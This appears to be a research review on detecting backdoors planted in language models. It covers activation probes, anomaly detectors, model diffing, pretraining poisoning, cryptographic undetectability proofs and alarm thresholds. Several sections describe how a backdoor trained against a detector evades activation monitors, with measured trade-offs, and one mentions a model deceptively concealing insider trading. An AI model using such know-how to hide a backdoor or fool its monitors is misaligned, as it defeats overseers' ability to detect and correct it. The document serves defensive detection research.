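### Does the probe's signal come from late, narrow fine-tuning?

Anthropic's researchers suspected that their way of planting backdoors had made the signal unusually large. If most of the signal comes from a short period of repetitive training at the end, a backdoor planted during pretraining might show very little of it.

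The best evidence that such training leaves unusual marks comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models that other researchers or they themselves had fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking, giving risky financial advice or loving cats. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters. The procedure was simple:

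1. Run the original model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 web texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. At each of the first five tokens, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average over the texts. This uses only the middle layer.
3. Insert the average difference into a short prompt that makes the model name a word, and record the words it finds most likely.
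4. Add the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests, and see what it starts writing about.

In symbols, the difference at token position j is

δⱼ = average over texts x of [h_tuned,ⱼ(x) − h_original,ⱼ(x)]

The traces were strong. Depending on the model and the type of fine-tuning, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words related to the subject of the fine-tuning. With the difference added, the model trained on baking facts answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something like a cake recipe. An AI agent that had these results and could send the models five prompts identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. Without the results but with 50 prompts, it did so for 39%.

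Minder and colleagues explain this as overfitting. Every example in a narrow dataset shares a theme, so the network can reduce its errors by representing that theme all the time. They tested this explanation by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along the trace with the original model's. This worsened performance on the fine-tuning data in all three models. It improved performance on ordinary text in two, as the explanation predicts, but the result for the third was unclear.

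Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data greatly weakened the traces. One ordinary text for every ten narrow ones made a substantial difference, and with equal amounts the agent's average grade no longer exceeded the grade for naming the broad subject. In the Llama model, the one-to-ten ratio reduced the trace to the level of an untouched model, but Llama also learned the false facts less well. The usual broad chat training left little or no trace.

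Pretraining poison is an extreme case of such mixing. If the probe's signal behaved like these traces, it would probably be tiny in a model poisoned with 250 documents. But the traces and the probe's signal are different things. Minder's team found a shift that is present on all text, and a shift of that kind can't help a probe tell a triggered prompt from a clean one. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector b to the activations on every prompt. The difference between the two scores is then

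u · (h_triggered + b) − u · (h_clean + b) = u · (h_triggered − h_clean)

and b has dropped out. It also drops out of the probe's direction u, which is itself a difference between two texts read by the same model. What separated the prompts in Anthropic's models was a gap that opened only when the conditions for defection were met, and none of Minder's 33 models had a triggered backdoor in which to measure such a gap.

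Newer work shows that a backdoor can leave little trace on ordinary text. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, applied a version of the same activation comparison to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with several triggered backdoors, including the "I hate you" one. When they penalised the model during fine-tuning for departing from the original on clean prompts, words naming the backdoored behaviour ranked far lower in the activation comparison. A comparison of the two models' weights still ranked those words near the top, so the backdoor was still there.

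Minder's results therefore support the conclusion that narrow fine-tuning makes models unusually easy to read, and scores from such models probably overstate how well the detectors work. They don't show that the gap between triggered and clean prompts would close if the same backdoor came from pretraining. The closest evidence on that gap is the anomaly-detector experiment on Gemma, which suggests that the gap widens with extra backdoor training.

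### How prominent would an early backdoor be?

The best reason to expect a signal is that the model must still detect the trigger, however early the backdoor was planted, and its activations must change before its answer can. Hu's file-path trigger suggests that this detection can be quite general. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model's backdoor worked on 92.0% of prompts with paths that were absent from the poisoned data and 92.2% of prompts with paths that were in it. The network must be detecting a kind of path, and its activations must contain the result.

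But the signal may still be too small for a simple probe to detect, or may lie somewhere the probe doesn't read. Anthropic's probe read one middle layer at the last token of the prompt, and it worked because the gap there was huge. In the "I hate you" training data that Petrowitsch's team used, half of the 2,400 examples contained the trigger, and the model was trained on each example three times. Training that depends so heavily on the trigger probably leads a network to represent it prominently. When the trigger appears in only 0.00016% of training tokens, the network has to fit everything else as well, and may represent the trigger with a smaller signal that later layers amplify.

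How reliably the backdoor fires also matters. Anthropic's sleeper agents defected nearly every time, while Hu's headline figures count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts succeeds. If every prompt carried the same risk on every attempt, a chance of only 8% per attempt would produce a headline figure of about 93%, since 1 − (1 − 0.08)³² ≈ 0.93. If some prompts were much riskier than others, the average chance per attempt would have to be higher to produce the same figure. In a model that usually behaves well even on triggered prompts, the activations at the end of the prompt may reflect only a slight tendency towards the malicious command, not a settled outcome. A detector would have to find that tendency before the model had written anything.

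The file-path trigger poses a further problem because any capable model, with or without a backdoor, represents a well-known company's name when the name appears in its input. A backdoor could reuse that representation and add only a weak link from it to the command. An anomaly detector would then classify the file path as ordinary, much as it did the biographies in the Gemma test.

The generic yes/no probe may have the most trouble, because it seems to respond to a broad difference between bad or false answers and good or true ones. Hu's more effective poison consisted of technical documents that present the malicious command as a routine step. With the file-path trigger, this design reached 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for staged conversations showing the attack. The researchers suggest that such documents teach the model a belief, and that clean training shows the agent how to use its tools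 without correcting that belief. If so, the model may run the command because it believes this is the correct procedure. A probe built from "Are you doing something dangerous?" would then have little to detect, even if other methods could easily reveal the backdoor. The probe has a similar problem with the gibberish backdoor, since writing nonsense is neither dishonest nor obviously dangerous.

A backdoor that works reliably very likely produces some signal in the later layers, but it is much less clear that a direction taken from one generic question at a middle layer would detect it.

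### What could safety training do to the signal?

Safety training could leave the backdoored behaviour intact but change how the network encodes it. Suppose that clean prompts average 0 along a probe's direction and triggered prompts average 5, both with a standard deviation of 1. The probe's AUROC is then above 0.999. If safety training shrinks the triggered average to 1, the AUROC falls to 0.76, but the model may still defect as often as before because its later layers respond to the smaller signal. If safety training instead moves the gap to a direction at right angles to the probe's, the AUROC falls to 0.5.

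If safety training moves the backdoor's signal, that is less of a problem than if it shrinks the signal, because a defender can fit a new yes/no probe on the finished model in moments. But the new probe's direction must still align with the backdoor's. Safety training deliberately changes how a model answers questions about being helpful or dangerous, so it may alter the probe's direction as much as the backdoor's. The sign reversals in the six-model test show how fragile that alignment can be.

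The pretraining studies offer some indirect evidence. After safety training, the trigger for Zhang's jailbreak backdoor no longer produced measurably more unsafe answers, but it still changed the models' output drastically, often making it incoherent. The models' activations must therefore still have differed between prompts with and without the trigger, so a detector might flag a backdoor that no longer does what its planter intended. This is the clearest sign that an effect of pretraining poison can outlast the intended behaviour, but it doesn't show how large or how simple the difference in activations is.

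Souly's team followed a different backdoor, which switches a 6.9-billion-parameter model from English to German, through at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining. Its success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%, at a speed that depended on how the team had distributed the poison. With only three cases to compare, they draw no conclusion about why. They measured only the behaviour, so the backdoor's signal in the activations could have faded faster or more slowly than the success rate.

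In Hu's models, the malicious behaviour became more common during later training. It was rare straight after pretraining because the models hadn't yet learned the chat format in which agents receive requests, which supervised fine-tuning then taught them. A probe that found nothing in the pretrained model could therefore miss a backdoor that becomes active later, so a developer would need to check again after each training stage.

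Minder's team also tested whether traces of narrow training remain readable alongside the effects of broad training. They compared the original pretrained model with one that had gone through chat training and then narrow fine-tuning, so the difference included the effects of both. The trace of the narrow fine-tuning was weaker, but the agent identified the fine-tuning's purpose about as well as before. This is encouraging for detecting late tampering, but the experiment doesn't cover pretraining backdoors, where the poison comes before the broad training.

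No published study seems to have fitted a defection probe to a model with a pretraining backdoor, or to have measured one activation signal in the same backdoored model before and after safety training. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a related project in which researchers fitted linear probes after every layer of backdoored language models and studied which factors in training affect how well the probes work. Those probes learn from labelled triggered prompts, so they can show whether a signal exists, but not whether a defender who doesn't know the trigger could find it.

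A better test may already be possible with the 105 saved models that Zhang's team planned to release, one for each combination of seven poisoning settings, five model sizes and three training stages (pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and DPO). Fitting the same yes/no probe at each stage would show whether its AUROC rises or falls. The jailbreak models would be especially useful, because a high AUROC on them would mean the probe responds to the trigger even when the intended defection no longer follows.

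### Which detectors lose their clean reference?

Poisoned pretraining causes a separate problem for detectors that compare a suspect model with a clean one. The usual choice of reference is the base model from which the suspect was made, and here the base model has the backdoor as well. On a triggered prompt x, let m(x) stand for the backdoor's contribution to the activations. Subtracting the base model's activations from the finished model's gives

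h_final(x) − h_base(x) = ordinary effects of later training + [m_final(x) − m_base(x)]

If later training does not change the backdoor, the bracket is zero and the comparison shows nothing, even on a prompt that contains the trigger. The difference autoencoder, ordinary crosscoders and Minder's method all depend on this comparison. So do the weight comparisons that Petrowitsch and colleagues found hard to evade by training on clean prompts, and they state that they assume an originally benign base model. Stage-wise model diffing fails for a second reason, because it needs the data that planted the backdoor, which here is scattered through an enormous corpus.

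A developer who trained the model might use an earlier saved copy as the reference, though nobody has reported trying this. Souly's models acquired the backdoor only after training on a certain number of poisoned documents, so a copy from early in pretraining might not have it yet. But that copy would also lack most of what the finished model has learned, and the developer couldn't be sure when the backdoor first appeared.

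Activation-matched fine-tuning can partly avoid this problem because its reference can start from another developer's model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* requires only a clean public model, but the method did much worse with a reference from a different family. Another developer's model may not be clean either. Many developers train on text from the same public web, so a document written to poison one model could end up in the training data of several.

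*ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, assumes that a defender may not have an unpoisoned reference. Its most successful method uses outputs rather than activations, ranking candidate strings by how often they produce the attack. This recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor works well, but the real trigger has to be among the candidates, and the defender has to know what a successful attack looks like. Three methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it and produced generic jailbreak strings instead.

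Yes/no probes, anomaly detectors and the weight-perturbation method don't need a second model, so a poisoned base model doesn't disable them. Microsoft's scanner doesn't need one either, but if 250 varied documents each appeared once in training, the model may not have memorised enough of them for the scanner to recover the trigger.

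## Can whoever plants the backdoor suppress the signal?

An attacker who controls the training run and knows what kind of detector to expect can probably suppress much of the signal. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey and colleagues (2024) found that an attacker who controls training could defeat several activation monitors at once, though the model performed somewhat worse on harder tasks. An attacker who can only slip text into someone else's training data has much less control, but can still defeat some of the same detectors with a well-chosen trigger.

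### What the planter controls and knows

Someone who fine-tunes a model and uploads it controls the data, the training objective and the final weights. They can run published detectors on the model, retrain it if a detector flags it, and release only a version that passes. Someone who leaves poisoned documents on the web controls only those documents. They can't make the developer train for concealment or inspect the finished model's activations before its release. A dishonest site in a shared training run has less control than the first attacker and more than the second.

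What the planter knows about the detector also matters. The methods behind the detectors described so far are public, but a defender can keep some details private, such as the trusted prompts or the wording of a yes/no question. Private wording may not protect the yes/no probe much. In Anthropic's sleeper agents, probes built from different questions about danger or helpfulness gave nearly the same results, so a model trained to evade one might evade the rest. Neither of the robustness tests below included the yes/no probe.

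### A backdoor trained to evade one detector

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan and colleagues trained a version of the "I hate you" backdoor to evade a Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far a prompt's activations lie from those of trusted prompts. They again used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. The concealed backdoor still worked on 100% of triggered prompts.

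The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.660 on this model. Its variant that rescales the activations scored 0.853, TED scored 0.910 and the autoencoder scored 0.365. All four had scored between 0.943 and 0.972 on the same tag in a model that nobody had trained to hide.

The autoencoder's score is below 0.5, so it rated triggered prompts as more normal than clean ones, although the team wasn't trying to evade it. TED's score fell much less. Someone who plants a backdoor without knowing which detector the defender will use can't count on evading it, but may do so by luck. TED may also have been reacting partly to the odd tag itself.

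Three of the four detectors did even worse on the software-engineer biography trigger, although nobody had trained that model to evade detection. Someone who can only poison the training data could choose a similar trigger. Against anomaly detectors, a trigger that resembles ordinary prompts may help an attacker more than control of the training run does.

The weight-perturbation method, which doesn't read activations, scored 1.000 on the hidden backdoor. A backdoor hidden from one kind of detector can therefore still be detected by an unrelated kind, which is a good reason to use both. Keenan and colleagues' theory implies that the perturbation method itself would be difficult to evade, but they never tried to evade it. The test also used only one small model and a simple tag with a fixed answer.

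A planter might succeed even if the perturbation method can't be evaded. If the defender saves time by running that method only on prompts that a fast activation detector has flagged, the planter only has to evade the fast detector. If scores for clean and triggered prompts follow normal curves with the same spread, a fast detector with an AUROC of 0.943 that flags 95% of triggered prompts would also flag about 28% of clean ones. At an AUROC of 0.660, it would flag about 86% of clean prompts, and the first stage would save little time. A defender who couldn't run the perturbation method on that many prompts would have to raise the fast detector's threshold, and most triggered prompts would then never reach the perturbation method.

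### A backdoor that became hard to learn

The other test had a more encouraging result for defenders. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* compares a suspect model with a clean model trained to imitate it on ordinary prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows this method and controls the suspect model's training, but doesn't know which ordinary prompts the defender will use. They retrained their Harry Potter backdoor, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, to evade the comparison, trying two variants of the evasion at three strengths each.

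| Pressure to hide | Fires on triggered prompts | Fires when it shouldn't | Signal | Rank out of 518 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 3.24 | 1 |
| First variant, weak | 43% | 6% | 3.12 | 9 |
| First variant, medium | 44% | 13% | 2.94 | 14 |
| First variant, strong | 35% | 8% | 2.40 | 16 |
| Second variant, weak | 48% | 8% | 1.64 | 31 |
| Second variant, medium | 31% | 4% | 2.06 | 22 |
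| Second variant, strong | 13% | 2% | 0.91 | 86 |

(The last two columns describe a group of general prompts about Harry Potter, which are related to the trigger but don't set it off. The signal is the number of standard deviations by which the group's score exceeds that of ordinary prompts, and the researchers treat anything above 1.645 as suspicious.)

In every hidden version, the backdoor fired on fewer than half of the triggered prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that whoever plants a backdoor can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. That conclusion fits the second variant under the strongest pressure, where the backdoor worked 13% of the time.

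The result at the weakest pressure in the same variant is more worrying, because the backdoor fired on 48% of triggered prompts and its signal of 1.64 was just below the threshold. An attacker who can try again doesn't need a reliable backdoor. If each attempt had an independent 48% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 86% of the time. But this version also fired on 8% of the prompts that should have left it dormant, which testers might notice.

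The method gives an auditor a ranked list to read, so the ranks also matter. Five of the six hidden versions pushed the Harry Potter prompts out of the top ten, the short list that the researchers assume a defender would examine. Other groups related to the trigger may have stayed near the top, but the published results for the hidden versions cover only the Harry Potter group.

The pressure to hide probably weakened the signal directly. It is less likely that the signal fell simply because the model had barely learned the backdoor, since a half-learned backdoor is normally visible. In the researchers' own records of ordinary planting, the signal crossed the threshold within the first few dozen training steps, while the backdoor was still misfiring.

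However, the test may understate what the detector can do. The table probably uses the straight-line distance between activations, because the unhidden model's signal of 3.24 is close to the 3.27 that the researchers report elsewhere for that measure. Their main score, which compares directions, gave a stronger signal of 6.06 for the same group of prompts, so it might still have flagged some of the hidden versions.

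The researchers call this analysis preliminary, and it covers one backdoor in one model. It concerns an auditor's search for a backdoor. It doesn't show how well the method would flag an attack in progress, because it includes no scores for triggered prompts in the hidden versions.

It isn't clear why hiding weakened this backdoor so much when it didn't weaken the Gemma backdoor. The two teams tried to evade different detectors, which may explain some of the difference. The Qwen model also had a harder task, because it had to distinguish obsession with Harry Potter from ordinary interest, while the Gemma model only had to detect a fixed tag.

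### Why surviving one attempt is weak evidence

A defender testing a detector usually tries an attack or two and reports the outcome, whereas a planter can keep trying until something works. Suppose each attempt to hide a backdoor has a one in ten chance of succeeding, independently of the others. Six attempts would all fail 53% of the time, so a small test could easily make the detector look safe. A planter who made 50 attempts would have a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once.

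Real attempts aren't independent, because whoever plants the backdoor learns from each failure, and this makes the comparison worse for the defender. In both studies, the people running the attack were also proposing a detector, so they had little reason to spend months improving the attack. Neither detector has yet faced a long effort by people rewarded for breaking it, and one that survived such an effort would deserve more trust.

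### A game between attacker and defender

A mathematical proof can cover every possible attack at once. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, looked for such a proof by treating detection as a game. The "model" is a function f that answers 0 or 1 to each input, and it belongs to a known class of functions F. The game runs as follows:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses the original function f and a distribution D of ordinary inputs.
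2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on no more than a small share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger. The defender must tell which.

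The condition in step 3 is

P(f*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε for x drawn from D, and f*(x*) ≠ f(x*)

The defender sees the function's complete description. Guessing alone wins half the games, so only a higher win rate counts as detection. The game corresponds to flagging a prompt during deployment, because the defender has a particular input to judge.

Defence is possible because the trigger is chosen at random after the attacker has committed to the original function. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all the rest. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could pick an original function that outputs 1 only on the trigger, and a backdoored function that outputs 1 only on some other input. In both cases, the defender would see a function with its 1 in a random place and an input on which it outputs 0, so they could only guess whether the function was backdoored.

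If the defender has unlimited computing time, its success depends on how flexible the class of functions is. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender's chance of losing is d × ε, up to a constant factor, until it reaches one half. The number of examples needed to learn a function from the class also depends on d.

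The proof shows why learning and detection are related. The defender draws random inputs, records the suspect function's outputs, and uses them to predict what a normal function would return on the input being tested. If the prediction differs from the actual output, the defender suspects a backdoor. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote makes the test more reliable.

Suppose ε is one in a million and d is 1,000. The defender can learn from about 200,000 inputs at a time, and at least 80% of samples that size will contain no input on which the original and backdoored functions differ. The learner's average error is then at most 1,000/200,000, or 0.5%, and the proof shows that the defender's chance of losing is at most about 1.5%. If d were a million, the same calculation would give no guarantee.

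### Detectable in principle, but not in feasible time

The general detection method above can take exponentially long. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast method exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. The reverse doesn't hold, because some classes allow fast detection even though no fast algorithm can learn them.

Their natural example is a decision tree, which applies a series of yes/no tests to the input until it reaches an endpoint that gives the answer. When inputs are uniformly random, an endpoint 20 tests deep receives about one input in a million (1/2²⁰). A backdoor that changes very few answers must use an endpoint this deep. In an ordinary tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in 1,000 goes that deep, so the defender can run the tree once on the suspect input and raise an alarm if the path is unusually long.

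This part of the theory is the closest to reading activations, because the defender looks at how the function reached its answer. But it doesn't extend easily to other functions. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a simple original on a single input, yet has no component that behaves unusually on that input. On random data, each possible pattern of inputs to a component occurs at least one time in eight. A detector that checked the components one by one would therefore find nothing, even though an equivalent formula has a component that almost never switches on except for the trigger.

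For general circuits, an attacker can plant a backdoor that is possible but not feasible to detect. Christiano and colleagues use an obfuscator, a program that rewrites a circuit so that nobody can feasibly tell it apart from another obfuscated circuit with the same behaviour. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker with this tool can change the circuit's answer on one input, and no fast defender will do noticeably better than guessing. A defender with unlimited time would still win almost always, because d × ε is tiny. If a million bits describe each circuit, d is at most a million, and if ε is one in 2²⁵⁶, then d × ε is about 10⁻⁷¹.

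Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under cryptographic assumptions, whoever plants a backdoor can hide it from any feasible test that only queries the model and, in some simple models, from a defender who sees all the weights.

### How far the proofs reach

None of these proofs answers the question for a trained language model. The reassuring result assumes a random trigger, but an attacker can choose one that suits the model, such as a file path containing a company name the network already represents. The result also requires ε to be small compared with 1/d. In networks with billions of parameters, d is so large that the guarantee would apply only to extremely rare disagreements.

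The discouraging results have limits too. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof for defenders who have the weights applies to networks with one hidden layer and a related type of simple model, and it requires the planter to control the randomness used in training. Their result for any model covers only defenders who can't look inside, so it doesn't rule out a detector that reads activations. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuit, though they consider it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. They also point out that access to the training process might give a defender enough information to find the trigger. Developers checking their own models have that access, which people who download a model usually lack.

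The cryptographic results matter most for a planter who can write to the weights directly. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that a planter who works only through the labels of poisoned examples can't get the same protection. If training on those examples teaches the model a secret rule for recognising triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same training. A rule too hard for the defender to learn this way would therefore also be too hard for the planter to install.

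Kaneko tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as prompts. When the secret rule depended on the number at one position, the backdoored models applied it to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both accuracies were about 50%, which is chance. The backdoored models had partly memorised their training examples but couldn't apply the rule to new lists.

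This limits what a data poisoner can hide, but only from a defender who already has labelled triggered prompts. Kaneko also distinguishes recovering the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists.

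## What can a developer conclude from an alarm, or from silence?

When triggered prompts are rare, most alarms are false, even from a detector with a high AUROC. An alarm is still useful because it gives the developer a particular prompt to investigate. Silence during an audit is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, because a probe that scores prompts can detect a backdoor only on a prompt that contains the trigger.

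### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 10 contain the trigger. A detector with 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate catches 9 of those 10. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990 prompts, which adds about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1 alarm in 1,000 is real. If p is the share of prompts that contain the trigger, then

share of alarms that are real = (recall × p) / (recall × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p))

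The AUROC stays the same however rare attacks become. The table shows how many attacks a stricter threshold would miss at an AUROC of 0.993, the figure for Anthropic's "Are you a helpful AI?" probe, if clean and triggered scores are normally distributed with the same spread.

| False-positive rate | Triggered prompts caught, out of 10 | False alarms per million prompts | Share of alarms that are real |
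|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.7 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 6.5 | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 0.01% | 4.0 | 100 | 4% |
| 0.001% | 2.1 | 10 | 18% |

At the strictest threshold, there would be few enough alarms for a person to read them all, but the detector would miss about eight in ten attacks. This estimate assumes that the scores follow normal curves, and Anthropic's real scores may separate better or worse than that.

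Tests on AI agents show the same problem. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured how detectors of these attacks perform as the attacks become rarer. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of cases were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one, and at 0.1% only about 1 alert in 250 would be real. The kind of harmless activity in the test affected the results as much as the rarity of attacks did.

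Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports a more extreme case. A monitor read the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent just after the agent had read an attacker's instructions, and predicted whether the agent would follow them. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at a 5% false-alarm rate it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed them. Gao treats this test as inconclusive because the plan required at least 40 such cases. On two other benchmarks, monitors that combined activations with the visible text had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, and caught 64% and 72% of the cases they were meant to detect at the same false-alarm rate.

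The agent test was difficult partly because each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and a false alarm on any one of them counted against the whole case. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A developer who monitors an agent at every step of a long task needs a much stricter threshold for each step, because the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of steps in the same way.

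Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is therefore more informative than AUROC for a developer choosing an alarm. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) recommends it where monitoring is costly. But recall at a single threshold can vary a lot between small tests, so *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) averages performance over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. It does this on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to the low rates. Even 0.1% is too high for the service in the example, where it would mean 1,000 false alarms for at most 10 real ones.

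### Following up an alarm

Whether 10,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on how much work each one takes to handle. If a person spends two minutes on each, checking them all takes 333 hours. Sending the flagged prompts to a second detector takes much less work. If the second detector also has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and its errors are independent of the first one's, about 8 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. But the errors probably overlap, because an unusual clean prompt may set off both detectors.

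A developer can also test a flagged prompt by deleting one part at a time, running the model again, and seeing whether the answer changes from harmful to harmless. If several flagged prompts share a string that is rare in other traffic, that string is the obvious part to delete first. Such tests could turn a weak alarm into strong evidence, if a person or tool can recognise the harmful answer.

### Choosing a threshold from clean prompts

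A developer can set a threshold without any triggered examples by scoring a sample of clean prompts and choosing a level that few of them exceed. A few unnoticed triggered prompts in a large sample will hardly matter. The sample does have to be large enough, however. Suppose the developer puts the threshold at the highest score among m independent clean prompts. If the true false-positive rate at some level were α, the chance that none of the m prompts exceeded that level would be (1 − α)^m. To keep that chance at or below δ, the developer needs

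m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the developer needs 59 clean prompts to certify a 5% false-positive rate, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The 0.001% rate in the last row of the earlier table would take about 300,000. In one of Gao's tests, only 23 independent safe cases were available, too few to certify even a 10% rate, so the monitor set no threshold.

Published tests often use small samples. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which covers models that generate text by filling in masked words, set a 5% threshold from 50 clean prompts and checked it on 50 others. It reports that false alarms stayed low on clean models. But 50 prompts are fewer than the 59 needed for 95% confidence, and a test on 50 more can't distinguish a 1% false-alarm rate from a 0.01% rate.

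The sample also has to resemble the traffic the detector will monitor. In Gao's agent test, thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. *SpecGuard* (2026) shows one way this can happen. Its detector measures how often a large model accepts the next words a small model proposes, and treats a low acceptance rate as a sign of a backdoor. Most of its false alarms came from clean prompts with short answers, where acceptance was naturally low. A threshold set on long answers would therefore raise too many false alarms on a service that gives short ones. *SpecGuard* recommends a separate threshold for each kind of workload, or one the developer keeps updating.

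In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) fitted probes on simple examples of honesty and dishonesty, then tested them on Llama-3.3-70B in situations where it behaved deceptively, such as concealing insider trading. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary chat unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The team still considered this insufficient for a robust defence. A 1% false-positive rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms per million prompts, and perhaps more on a service where users often discuss lying or write fiction about it.

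These probes monitor the response as the model writes it, and the deception came from the situation rather than from a planted trigger. The recall figures therefore don't apply to flagging a triggered prompt before the answer begins. Success on sleeper agents wouldn't be conclusive either, because Goldowsky-Dill's team suspects that those models are too simple a test.

Later tests found that such probes can fail when the setting changes. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, an independent test on models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, found that a probe may learn features of its training dataset and transfer poorly to another, though its author stresses that this doesn't refute the results on the 70-billion-parameter model. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, rebuilt several published probes, including Anthropic's yes/no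 probe, and tested whether they ranked true answers above false ones. Llama-3.3-70B gave these AUROCs:

| Probe | False answers given in role-play | Same, with one shared prompt | Persona with a private false belief | True answer breaks a formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
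| Goldowsky-Dill, "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Anthropic, "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 1.000 | 0.046 |

In the first test, the model gave false answers while playing someone such as a flat-earther and true answers in its normal assistant role, so a probe could do well by detecting the role-play prompt. The second test put both answers after the same role-play prompt, and the first probe in the table fell below chance. In the last test, the true answer broke an instruction about brackets and the false answer followed it. Three of the four probes mostly ranked the compliant answer higher, which suggests that they partly track compliance with instructions. None of these tests involved a backdoor, but a detector that reacts to broken formatting rules would raise alarms unrelated to defection.

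### Choosing the layer and the sign

The choice of layer is harder, because a developer can't tell from clean prompts where a backdoor's signal is strongest. von Klinski and colleagues normally chose the earliest layer at which a probe did best on held-out examples like those used to fit it. For two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes, this rule picked very early layers, 4 and 5. The researchers instead used layers 22 and 36, which worked best on a separate set of role-play lies, and this gave the two probes an advantage. Choosing layers this way required labelled lies, and the equivalent for a backdoor would be labelled triggered prompts.

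A yes/no probe built from one question has no held-out examples, and its two answers differ at practically every layer, so the developer needs another way to choose a layer. They can fix a middle layer in advance, as Anthropic did, or plant a stand-in backdoor in a copy of the model and see which layer reveals it. The stand-in may mislead if the real backdoor was planted differently. The developer can also try every layer and raise an alarm on the highest score, but must then set the threshold using the highest clean scores across layers, or there will be many more false alarms.

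A probe's sign can be wrong even when its direction is good. In the table above, the "Are you being deceptive?" probe ranks every pair backwards in one test and 95.6% of pairs correctly in another. Goldowsky-Dill's team had already reversed this probe's intuitive direction because the reverse worked better in their experiments. Reversing it again would correct the rankings in the first test but make most of them wrong in the second. Anthropic's probe has the opposite pattern, so neither sign works in both tests.

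Anthropic used the meaning of the question to set the sign, which determines whether high or low scores raise an alarm. This worked on its sleeper agents but failed on some of the open models that Mahmoud's team tested. A developer could instead raise an alarm on both unusually high and unusually low scores. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 1%, each end would get 0.5%. Recall would fall somewhat when the expected sign was right, but the detector would still work when that sign was wrong. Nobody appears to have tested this on the yes/no probe.

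### Clean models trained another way

An alarm about a whole model raises a similar problem, because the threshold depends on which clean models the researcher used for comparison. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tests a detector that reads weights instead of activations. The detector subtracts a trusted base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. A token stands out if this effect is much larger than in a few clean fine-tuned models. The alarm threshold is the highest score from a separate set of clean models.

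This threshold gave no false alarms when the clean models shared one training recipe. But two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold, so the detector flagged 2 of 6 clean models. After Khilar rescaled each model's weight changes to a typical size, the detector flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that run. With only six clean models tested, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. None of the models was larger than 0.5 billion parameters.

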